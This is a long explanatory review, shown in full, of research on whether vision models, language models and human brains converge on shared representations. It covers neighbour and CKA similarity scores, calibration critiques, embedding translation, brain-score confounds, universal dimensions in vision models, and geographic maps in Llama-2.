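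They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received the images, and the language models received only the captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they computed the neighbour score with *k* = 10 between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, matched the language models more closely than the other vision models did.

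All the scores were low. The highest was about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

They chose the neighbour score after early tests with CKA showed only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also depends on how similar unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, are in each model. This is reasonable, but the choice limits what the trend can show. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the idealised learners in the mathematical derivation match on every distance, whereas neighbour overlap is a much weaker kind of agreement.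 Two models can have the same neighbours but very different distances, as the example of the mouse and the rat shows.

### Finding the true zero

Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can get higher scores without being more alike.

A model's width, the number of dimensions in its vectors, can inflate its similarity to other models as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose two unrelated models give every item a random vector with many more dimensions than there are items. The vectors within each model will be nearly perpendicular, so each item is similar only to itself. Both models' similarity tables then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else, which makes CKA close to 1.

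Shi and colleagues give the exact chance level. If one shuffles the items in one model, the average CKA is

√(*P*_A*P*_B) / (*n* − 1),

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the participation ratios of the two sets of vectors, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. With 1,024 items, two models with participation ratios of 50 get a CKA of about 0.05 by chance, and two models with ratios of 300 get about 0.29. The neighbour score's chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on width.

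Reporting only the highest similarity score between any two layers favours deep models, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 have 288 pairs, while two models with 40 layers each have 1,600. Scores vary partly by chance, so the highest of 1,600 will usually exceed the highest of 288, even if the deeper models are no more similar.

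Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched items:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, and set a threshold *τ* that only about 5 per cent of the resulting scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score *s* with (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or with 0 if *s* is below *τ*.

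Calibration turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20, and leaves a perfect score at 1. In tests on artificial models made of random numbers, raw scores rose with the number of layers, but calibrated scores did not.

They then returned to the 1,024 Wikipedia images and compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure of the whole geometry, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after calibration.

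Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. Landau and Keren take the result as a sign that the alignment behind the Platonic hypothesis may partly reflect spurious correlations. This criticism is fair for raw CKA scores, but the neighbour scores passed the test.

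### A problem with the correction

A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one, and Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. They found that the threshold *τ* tracks the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.23, so the larger model now appears less similar to the vision model, perhaps only because some of its other layers vary in many directions.

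The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA score for four families of language models. A correlation of 1 means that the score always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, instead of searching for the best match, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. This suggests that Gröger and colleagues' calibration is a sound test of whether any layers match better than chance, but a poor way to rank models by how well they match. But the search over layers does not fully explain the reversal. They predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of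 layers separately before choosing the best, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88.

Their results don't establish that whole geometries converge either. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance. In the BLOOMZ family, at least, the trends in both CKA and the neighbour score also depended on whether researchers clipped unusually large values in the vectors before comparing them, as Huh and colleagues had. Without clipping, the middle layers became less similar to the vision models as size increased. CKA's correlation with size went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the neighbour score's went from 0.84 to −0.92.

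### Enlarging the comparison set

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a different objection, that models can agree because the test set is small. In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any vehicle, and a vision model and a language model can agree on it because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger set, the vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are good matches, but they are different items, so the models no longer agree.

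To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched larger sets for each item's neighbours. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and a 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

| Comparison set | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million items from the web | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is 10 in 15 million. But if the models had the same representation, they would agree no matter how large the set was.

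The score stayed stable when *k* grew in proportion to the set, at *n*/100, which is about 10 neighbours among 1,024 items and 150,000 among 15 million. With *k* fixed at 10, the models' representations have to match on much finer distinctions in the larger set.

To check whether the score falls for any two models as the set grows, Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind on up to a million items. At *k* = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 throughout, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores between models of the same kind fell by at most half, while those between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold.

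This comparison is not quite fair, because two vision models receive the same pixels, while a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues therefore had another AI model write descriptions of about 500 words for each image. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the set grew. The same pattern appeared with other models, and when the researchers chose the best layers again for each set. Missing information therefore explains part of the gap, but not why scores keep falling as the set grows.

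Shi and colleagues measured how quickly the score falls, using sets of 256 to 16,384 images and *k* = 10. Based on their estimates, doubling the set multiplies the score by about 0.67 for a vision model and a language model, 0.86 for two vision models, and 0.99 for two copies of a language model trained from different random starting weights. For unrelated models, the factor would be 0.5. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison, and Koepke and colleagues give a similar explanation. But the scale changed in the same way for every pair, so the different rates show that vision and language models agree less on fine distinctions than models of the same kind do.

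### Many captions and newer models

Huh and colleagues paired each image with one caption, although an image or caption can have many matches. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of including several matches, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each written prompt. The neighbour score fell as they added more captions or images, even though they counted any caption or image from the right source as a match.

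A similarity score based on nearest neighbours can fall even when neither model has changed. If twelve images illustrate one prompt, each image's nearest neighbours will mostly be the other images of that prompt. The prompt appears only once, so its neighbours must be other prompts, and the mismatch lowers the score. When Koepke and colleagues adjusted the size of each neighbourhood to how crowded it was, and treated items from one source as a unit, the score remained stable. This result is evidence against the usual way of measuring convergence rather than against convergence itself.

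They also checked whether similarity has kept rising with capability. Using the original method and 1,024 items, they compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with DINOv2. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the scores of newer, stronger models. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off, and the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average score. The result was the same when they left out models with extra training after the text-prediction stage. When they measured capability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the trend partly continued.

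The levelling-off does not refute the claim that better models converge, because the vision models all came from one family, DINOv2. A language model cannot keep getting closer to DINOv2 if DINOv2 lacks some of what the language model represents. All four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result. A proper test would improve the vision and language models together, which Koepke and colleagues leave to future work. For now, there is little basis for extending the 2024 trend line to stronger language models.

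### What counts as local

Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. both find that vision and language models share neighbours among 1,024 items. Gröger et al. call this agreement local because it concerns only each item's ten closest neighbours. Koepke et al. call it coarse because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, which would be 10,000 images in a set of a million. They think the neighbour score, which survives calibration, and the CKA score, which shrinks under it, both reflect the same broad categories.

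Koepke and colleagues looked for these categories in the photographs of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and compared CKA with representational similarity analysis, which depends on the order of the dissimilarities. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level between two vision models, while representational similarity reached 51 to 58 per cent. CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which items differ most. When they kept only the top three directions of each model, representational similarity was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

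Language models from different families ranked images of the same class similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the remaining directions are not noise. Each kind of model therefore has a consistent fine structure, but the structure differs between the two kinds.

However, relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models agreed about as much within classes, such as among dogs, as between classes, such as dogs and cars. Within classes, they reached 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Between classes, they scored 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. Agreement still falls sharply when the models must pick the same ten neighbours out of millions.

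Koepke and colleagues have the better argument about the word "local", because a neighbourhood that would contain 10,000 images in a larger collection is local only relative to a small sample. But they do not overturn the finding that the agreement is real, and they reproduce its growth with capability in a set of a million items at *k* = *n*/100. Gröger and colleagues tested whether similarity rises with capability, so their results do not show that vision and language models have different overall geometries. They also used the original Wikipedia captions, which are so short that even two language models from different families showed less agreement on them than on longer descriptions.

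The same question arises when researchers compare maps of places. With 200 cities and *k* = 10, the neighbour score compares each city's 10 nearest neighbours, 5 per cent of the set. Two models could score well by putting cities in the right countries, even if they disagreed about where each city lies within its country.

### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing the neighbour score with CKA mixes up two differences. CKA covers the whole set of items, while the neighbour score covers only small neighbourhoods. CKA also depends on the distances between items, while the neighbour score depends only on which items are neighbours. To separate these differences, the researchers needed a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances.

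They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-animal example, the vision model's tree links robin to sparrow, sparrow to bat, bat to mouse, and mouse to rat. The language model's tree links robin to sparrow, bat to mouse, mouse to rat, and rat to robin. Three of the four links are the same, so the score is 0.75.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, and after the same calibration, the tree score, like the neighbour score, generally rose with capability. You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this requirement stricter, both scores fell and their trends flattened. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

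The claim about distances is well supported, though the disagreements may be small. When the scoring was set so that a 10 per cent mismatch in length reduces the credit for a link to 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. Mismatches of around 10 per cent would be enough to explain these drops.

The claim about global structure has much weaker support. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score at *k* = 1. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance but showed no clear trend with model size.

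Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models rank all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them, as in the mouse and rat example. If so, a curve relating one model's distances to the other's should fit much better than a straight line. The curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the difference. The models order the distances differently, so stretching one model's distances would not make them match the other's.

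### Translating between models without paired examples

The best evidence for a shared geometry comes from models that all process text. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with related meanings have similar vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a system that translates one such model's vectors into another's. It learns to do this from a collection of vectors from each model, without being given both models' vectors for the same passage.

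Translating between the collections this way is possible only if they have similar and distinctive shapes. Suppose someone has two unlabeled maps of the same cities, one of them rotated. They could still match the cities by lining up clusters and gaps if the maps agree on distances. If every city were equally far from every other, or if the maps had different layouts, the person couldn't tell which city was which. The system learns to map both collections into a shared space, and training rewards translations that return to the starting vector when translated back.

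In one test, Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one embedding model into the spaces of two others. The translated vector was closest to the correct passage's vector 99 per cent of the time for one target model and 95 per cent for the other. Without translation, the correct passage ranked about 4,100th on average. *Optimal transport*, a standard way of matching two clouds of points, never ranked the correct passage first, although its output had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct vectors for one of the targets. Average similarity can therefore be high even when no individual passage is correctly identified. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) addresses the same task with linear transformations.

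Unpaired translation is a harder test than a similarity score. It finds matching points from geometry alone, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's method needs labels for the activity patterns. Fodor and Lepore's objection still applies to meaning, because matching the points does not establish what they represent, just as someone could line up two unlabelled maps without learning that they show France.

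But these models share more than the world that text describes. They receive the same kind of input, have similar designs and are trained on similar text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were even more similar to one another than trained ones, so architecture alone can produce agreement when models read the same text. Random weights would not explain why vec2vec works between quite different vectors, but similar training might. The result for untrained models fits the high agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between models of the same kind. They warn that attempts to match images and text without paired examples have succeeded only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes of objects. So there is good evidence that text models share a detailed geometry, but not that language and vision models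 do.

### Which parts of the representations agree

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a set of attributes for each object. If so, removing whatever is peculiar to each model should increase their agreement. They tested this with 30 sets of vectors from text, image and combined models. Subtracting each model's average vector raised the neighbour score for every pair. Switching to sparse features usually raised it too, especially between images and text. MAE, a family of vision models, had matched others unusually poorly in the 2024 study, but most of that gap disappeared.

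This suggests that raw scores understate what models share. Bangachev and colleagues used samples of 1,000 items, about as many as Huh and colleagues, so their results don't show that the models agree in fine detail. The models they tested also had at most 4 billion parameters.

They also found that agreement depends on the items being compared. Language models and text-embedding models agreed better about common words than about rare ones. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency, which is how errors normally shrink as a sample grows. A word four times as common should have about half the loss. The pattern remained when they considered only nouns, or only words that every model treats as a single token. Models that have seen too few examples of a word each make their own errors about it, so some divergence comes from limited data and should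 shrink with more training.

Brian Cheung, one of the original authors, has since studied how agreement between models varies from image to image. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues rotated the vectors of four vision models to line them up as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the models placed each of the 1,024 Wikipedia images. Images on which the vision models agreed had up to twice the vision–language similarity of other images. Removing the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised this similarity for every combination of vision and language model they tested.

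The finding does not resolve the objection from Koepke and colleagues, because it comes from the same small set of images. It does show that a single average hides large differences between items, though Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the images that models agree on have in common. Frequency partly explains which words models agree on. If the same holds for place names, language models should agree more about where Paris is than about where a small town is that few people have written about.

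## Comparing language models with brain recordings

AI models could all resemble one another and still be unlike a brain, so the convergence argument also needs evidence from brain recordings. Language models' hidden states predict brain activity in people reading or listening to stories. But much of the early predictive success came from sentence position, sentence length and the slowness of brain signals. The rest suggests that models and brains share information about word meanings. There is much less evidence that they process sentences in the same way.

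### How researchers calculate a brain score

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each scan divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*, typically two to four millimetres wide. Other studies use electrocorticography, which records from electrodes on the surface of the brain.

People read or hear some sentences while researchers record their brain activity, and the model processes the same sentences. For each voxel, the researchers then find the weights *w* that minimise

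Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ)² + *α*‖*w*‖²,

where *y*ᵢ is the voxel's response to sentence *i* and *h*ᵢ is the model's hidden state. The second term penalises large weights, because a hidden state with more dimensions than there are sentences could otherwise fit any responses at all. They use the weights to predict responses to sentences left out of the fitting. The *brain score* is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

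Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in a recording, so researchers estimate a *noise ceiling*, the highest score a model could get despite that noise. They can estimate it from how well one person's responses predict another's, for example. They then divide the brain score by this ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.6.

A model can have a high brain score without sharing the brain's geometry, because the regression can stretch some directions of the hidden state and ignore others. Representational similarity analysis compares the geometries directly, but it is less common. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found that 22 relied on regression.

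### A high score without any meaning

Suppose a voxel's response tends to rise over a passage, whatever the topic. Its responses to the four sentences of a passage about volcanoes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its responses to a passage about bees are 2, 1, 4 and 3. The model's hidden states contain each sentence's position, so a regression fitted to the volcano passage can learn to predict 1, 2, 3 and 4 for any passage. For the bee passage, this prediction has a correlation of 0.6 with the actual responses. If the noise ceiling is 0.75, dividing by it gives a final score of 0.8, even though the prediction uses no information about volcanoes or bees.

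Sentence length can have the same effect. Researchers often represent a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. If one coordinate averages 0.1 per word, it will be about 0.8 for an eight-word sentence and 1.6 for a sixteen-word one. The regression can use this coordinate to predict the response of any voxel that responds more to longer sentences. For a spoken story, adding up the vectors of the words heard during each scan would let the regression predict responses to word rate.

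The remedy is to fit a regression to the simple features alone, then measure how much the hidden states add.

### What GPT-2 XL was predicting

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. They took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised for predicting the next word. Models with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture is itself somewhat brain-like.

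In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all three datasets. They concentrated on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. One experiment had nine people and 384 sentences, and another had six people and 243 sentences. The voxels came from the language network, a set of cortical areas that respond to language.

Earlier analyses of these recordings tested the regression on randomly chosen sentences, so the training data often included neighbouring sentences from the same passage. Because fMRI signals change slowly, responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. Feghhi and colleagues built features that encode only which passage a sentence belongs to and which sentences are near it. These features predicted brain responses better than GPT-2 XL did, and accounted for 82 per cent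 of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the first experiment and 63 per cent in the second.

Keeping whole passages out of the training data instead roughly reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers. Across layers, scores from the two ways of splitting the data were correlated at −0.93 and −0.76. Conclusions about which layers are most like the brain had therefore depended on a flawed way of splitting the data.

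They held out whole passages and added features one group at a time. The table gives the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that each set of features accounts for. A *static* word vector is the same wherever the word appears, so it carries no information about context.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The above and static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
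| The above and the sense of each word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The above and sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Position and length alone accounted for 98.4 and 100 per cent of the untrained GPT-2 XL's scores, so those scores give no reason to think that the architecture is brain-like. Even the trained GPT-2 XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in responses to new passages, before any correction for noise.

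The other two datasets gave similar results. One contains recordings from 97 electrodes in five people who read eight-word sentences. A word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of the brain activity that GPT-2 XL explained. In the other, five people listened to stories, and GPT-2 XL predicted their brain activity no better than chance when the test used whole stories left out of the fitting.

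Some of these simple features count more against convergence than others. A match due to sentence length is irrelevant to convergence, but static word vectors carry information about what words mean. If they predict activity in a brain area, the model and that area share some of this information, as one would expect if both had learned about the same world. This match doesn't require the brain to combine words as a transformer does. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might explain more in datasets with many more recordings per person.

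### Replies and further controls

Other researchers have found matches that word meanings do not explain. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva controlled for word-level information and for how well the models predicted the next word, and the models still predicted some activity in language regions. Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties contribute to the match. Feghhi and colleagues' results allow for such an effect, since their full set of features did not account for 2 to 10 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained.

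Results from a larger dataset suggest that the effect of context is limited. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared static word vectors with the context-dependent vectors of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. BERT's vectors predicted some brain activity that static vectors did not, but were not consistently better overall.

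Yang and colleagues also tested three ways in which the models might compute like brains. They found that every layer of a model predicted much the same brain regions, whereas different layers should best predict different regions if successive layers corresponded to successive stages of processing in the brain. The prediction scores also did not follow the layer-by-layer pattern of either *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected each word is, or the number of dimensions that the representations effectively use. Yang and colleagues conclude that the match probably reflects information that survives from layer to layer, which is evidence for a shared representation but not for a shared algorithm.

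Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reached a more negative conclusion using two sets of recordings from electrodes inside the skull and one from magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces. Jia required a model to do four things:

- predict brain activity better than any control;
- reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains;
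- lose accuracy in specific ways when a particular kind of information is removed;
- come reasonably close to the noise ceiling.

One control used random features with as many dimensions as the model's. Another shifted the model's own features in time so that they no longer matched the words. The model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both the baseline and the strongest control. None of the 146 combined assessments passed.

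To show that the tests could detect a real match, Jia treated one set of brain recordings as the "model" for another. The recordings passed the similarity test in one dataset but failed it in a second. More seriously, the language models correlated positively with brain activity in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, even before Jia applied the controls, so there was little successful prediction for the controls to explain. The analysis gives a reason not to trust a single score, but it is weak evidence that successful predictions in other datasets are spurious.

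### Speakers and models of different languages

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used the recordings of *The Little Prince* to test whether the match depends on a particular language. They took three BERT models, each trained on a single language (English, Chinese or French), and aligned about 1,650 sentences across the three versions of the book. For each pair of models, they used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up one model's vectors with the other's, then tested it on the rest. Allowing only a rotation makes this a stricter test of shared geometry than regression.

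The average correlation was 0.115 after the similarity between untrained models was subtracted. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. The models therefore share some geometry, but these correlations are far too low to suggest nearly identical representations.

Zada and colleagues then fitted a regression from the English model's vectors to an English speaker's brain activity, and tested it on people listening in Chinese or French. It predicted their brain activity too, particularly in cortical regions involved in language and in following a story. The predictions were slightly worse than for listeners of the same language, with significant differences in areas that process speech sounds. Maps of how well each voxel could be predicted had a correlation of 0.974 between the same-language and cross-language tests, which means that prediction worked in the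 same places but doesn't measure how accurate it was.

A long sentence in English is usually long in French too, and the sentences come in the same order, so a translation could preserve some of the features that Feghhi and colleagues identified, as well as the meaning. Zada and colleagues describe an older experiment, done without a language model, in which Christopher Honey and colleagues played the same story to English speakers in English and to Russian speakers in Russian, and found similar activity over time in temporal, frontal and medial parietal cortex.

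If a model that has copied the concepts of English-speaking writers also predicts brain recordings from Chinese speakers, the two groups of people must already have something in common. The result may therefore be better evidence of convergence between people than between people and machines.

The story's language still made a difference. Zada and colleagues translated the story into 55 more languages, processed every version with a multilingual model, and tested how well each version predicted listeners' brain activity. The more similar a version's vectors were to those of the listener's own language, the better it predicted that activity, with a correlation of 0.87 for English speakers and 0.79 for French speakers. The book was written for a young audience and professionally translated to preserve its meaning, which probably made the languages look more alike than they usually are.

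### Do better models predict the brain better?

If the Platonic representation hypothesis extends to brains, whatever makes models converge should also bring them closer to brains. López-Cardona and colleagues derive three predictions from this idea. Brain scores should rise as models become larger and more capable, as they train on more kinds of tasks, and as they train on more kinds of input, such as images as well as text.

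The evidence on size is mixed. Richard Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Two other groups also found that larger models score higher. But larger models usually have longer hidden-state vectors, which give the regression more predictors. Yi-Chien Lin and colleagues measured only what training added, by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and dimensions, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

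Scores may also level off early. In one study, models trained on 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child might encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement at predicting text did not raise their scores. López-Cardona and colleagues judge that the evidence as a whole supports the prediction about size, but this seems generous. The evidence is consistent with an initial gain from training, but it doesn't establish that models keep getting closer to the brain as they improve.

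The main evidence on whether training on more tasks increases brain alignment comes from *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Khai Loong Aw and colleagues tested 25 models and found that instruction tuning raised alignment by an average of 6 per cent. Another group also found a benefit, but a third found none among models of the same size. Training on moral reasoning, or directly on brain recordings of people making moral judgements, did not consistently improve alignment.

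Some of these results need to be rechecked, because Feghhi and colleagues list both the study of 100 million words and the study of instruction tuning among those that tested on randomly chosen sentences from the passage-reading dataset. This flawed test could have hidden a real effect of further training or created a spurious effect of instruction tuning.

The prediction about several kinds of input has the most support. Models trained on both images and text generally predict higher-level brain regions better than models trained on only one of them, and models that combine video and sound outperform those that use only one. However, a model that receives both the pictures and the sound of a film has access to more of what viewers experience, and could predict their brain activity better for that reason alone. Jerry Tang and colleagues' result avoids part of this problem, because regressions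 fitted to brain activity recorded while people watched films also predicted brain activity while people listened to stories. The advantage also varies across the brain. In one study, combined models did better in language and social regions but not in visual areas.

### What vision models share with the visual cortex

Studies of vision come closer to testing whether brains share what models have in common. The *Little Prince* and passage-reading studies measure how well a whole model predicts brain recordings. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) instead examines more than 200,000 separate dimensions from image-processing networks.

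They compared the networks with fMRI recordings of eight people who had each viewed the same 872 photographs, using voxels throughout the visual cortex. For each dimension of a network, they calculated two numbers:

- *universality*, the median correlation when they predicted the dimension from each of the other networks;
- *brain similarity*, the average correlation when they predicted it from each person's brain activity.

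Predicting a network's activations from brain recordings reverses the usual direction. A network then cannot get a high score just by having many dimensions, because each one has to be predictable from the brain.

Most dimensions appeared in only one network and had little similarity to the brain. A minority appeared in nearly all the networks, and these were the most similar to the brain. The rank correlation between a dimension's universality across networks and its similarity to the brain was 0.61 for 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 0.65 for 19 networks with different architectures, and 0.68 for nine trained on different tasks.

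Part of this relationship arises because universal dimensions tend to be those along which a network's activity varies most. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions with one another, because random filters respond to regularities in photographs. Those dimensions were much less similar to the brain, so learning is responsible for much of the match.

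Chen and Bonner also reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions. Its similarity to the visual cortex, measured by representational similarity analysis, stayed about the same or rose slightly. A few shared dimensions can therefore produce the usual score, so such a score is little evidence about the rest of the representation.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, found a similar pattern in 162 models. They described each model by 50 dimensions, derived from the similarities between its representations of 22,248 pictures of objects. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in two macaques. The correlation across models was 0.74.

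Universality also correlated with human judgements, at 0.76, in a test where people viewed three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of their choices, a small but reliable improvement on the 37 per cent predicted by the other half. Chance would give 33 per cent.

Other people labelled what the dimensions seemed to represent. They found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food. The claim that models and brains agree about kinds of object is the weakest of the four claims about shared representations, and it doesn't show how closely they agree within each kind.

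These results support convergence, but not the usual explanation that models approach one representation as they get larger and better. A model's universality was unrelated to its accuracy at classifying images (correlation of −0.04) and its number of parameters (0.08), whereas that explanation implies clearly positive correlations with both. Among networks that differed only in their training task, those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. Mahner and colleagues caution that their collection favours models built for tasks that people find useful, so some of the agreement may reflect what developers choose to build.

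In 2024, Eghbal Hosseini and others linked convergence among networks to success at predicting brain responses, but only for whole groups of stimuli. In a later study of single images, Hosseini and colleagues found that disagreement among three vision models partly predicts where a fourth will depart from them, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.43. They propose using this measure to compare networks with brains, which could show whether the images that different models represent alike are also the ones that different people's brains represent alike.

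### The hippocampus and maps of space

These studies mostly use recordings from brain regions other than those where place cells and grid cells are found. The passage-reading recordings come from the language network, and Chen and Bonner used recordings from the visual cortex. Chen and Bonner also discarded information about where features appear in an image, because they wanted to compare only what the networks represent.

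Yang and colleagues included 16 subcortical regions from an atlas that covers the hippocampus, and found that language models predicted activity in both subcortical structures and the cortex. They were interested in the hippocampus because of its role in memory and in following a long story. Even an excellent prediction of hippocampal activity while people listened to *The Little Prince* would not establish that a person and a model have similar maps, because the listeners were not navigating.

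Their method could not have revealed a grid code in any case. A grid code represents position in the pattern of activity across cells, and they removed that pattern by averaging the signal over each whole region. In the corridor example, exactly one of the module's five cells is active at any given position, so the module's total activity never changes. Likewise, if the lattices in a real grid module are shifted evenly across the floor, their average is the same everywhere.

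None of these experiments compared a language model's map of places with activity in the hippocampus or entorhinal cortex. The 25 studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review also used recordings of people reading, listening or viewing, not navigating. A direct comparison would need brain activity for many places that the model also knows from text, such as the landmarks of a familiar city, recorded finely enough to distinguish one place from another. Researchers could then test whether places that produce similar brain activity also produce similar hidden states in the model. They would have to control for how often people mention each landmark and which landmarks they mention together, because either could make the two maps look alike even if the brain and the model don't represent distance in a similar way.

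## Geographic maps inside language models

The brain studies did not compare a language model's map of places with the hippocampus or entorhinal cortex, so the comparison has to be indirect. Researchers can work out what a model's map contains, where it comes from and whether the model uses it, and compare these properties with those of the brain's map. Language models clearly contain a good deal of geographic information, and word statistics largely explain how it could get there. There is less evidence about whether and how the models use it.

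### Reading latitude and longitude from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compiled three lists of place names, with 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The lists include cities and landmarks such as lakes, colleges and bridges. The researchers ran each name through three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and saved every layer's hidden state at the name's last token.

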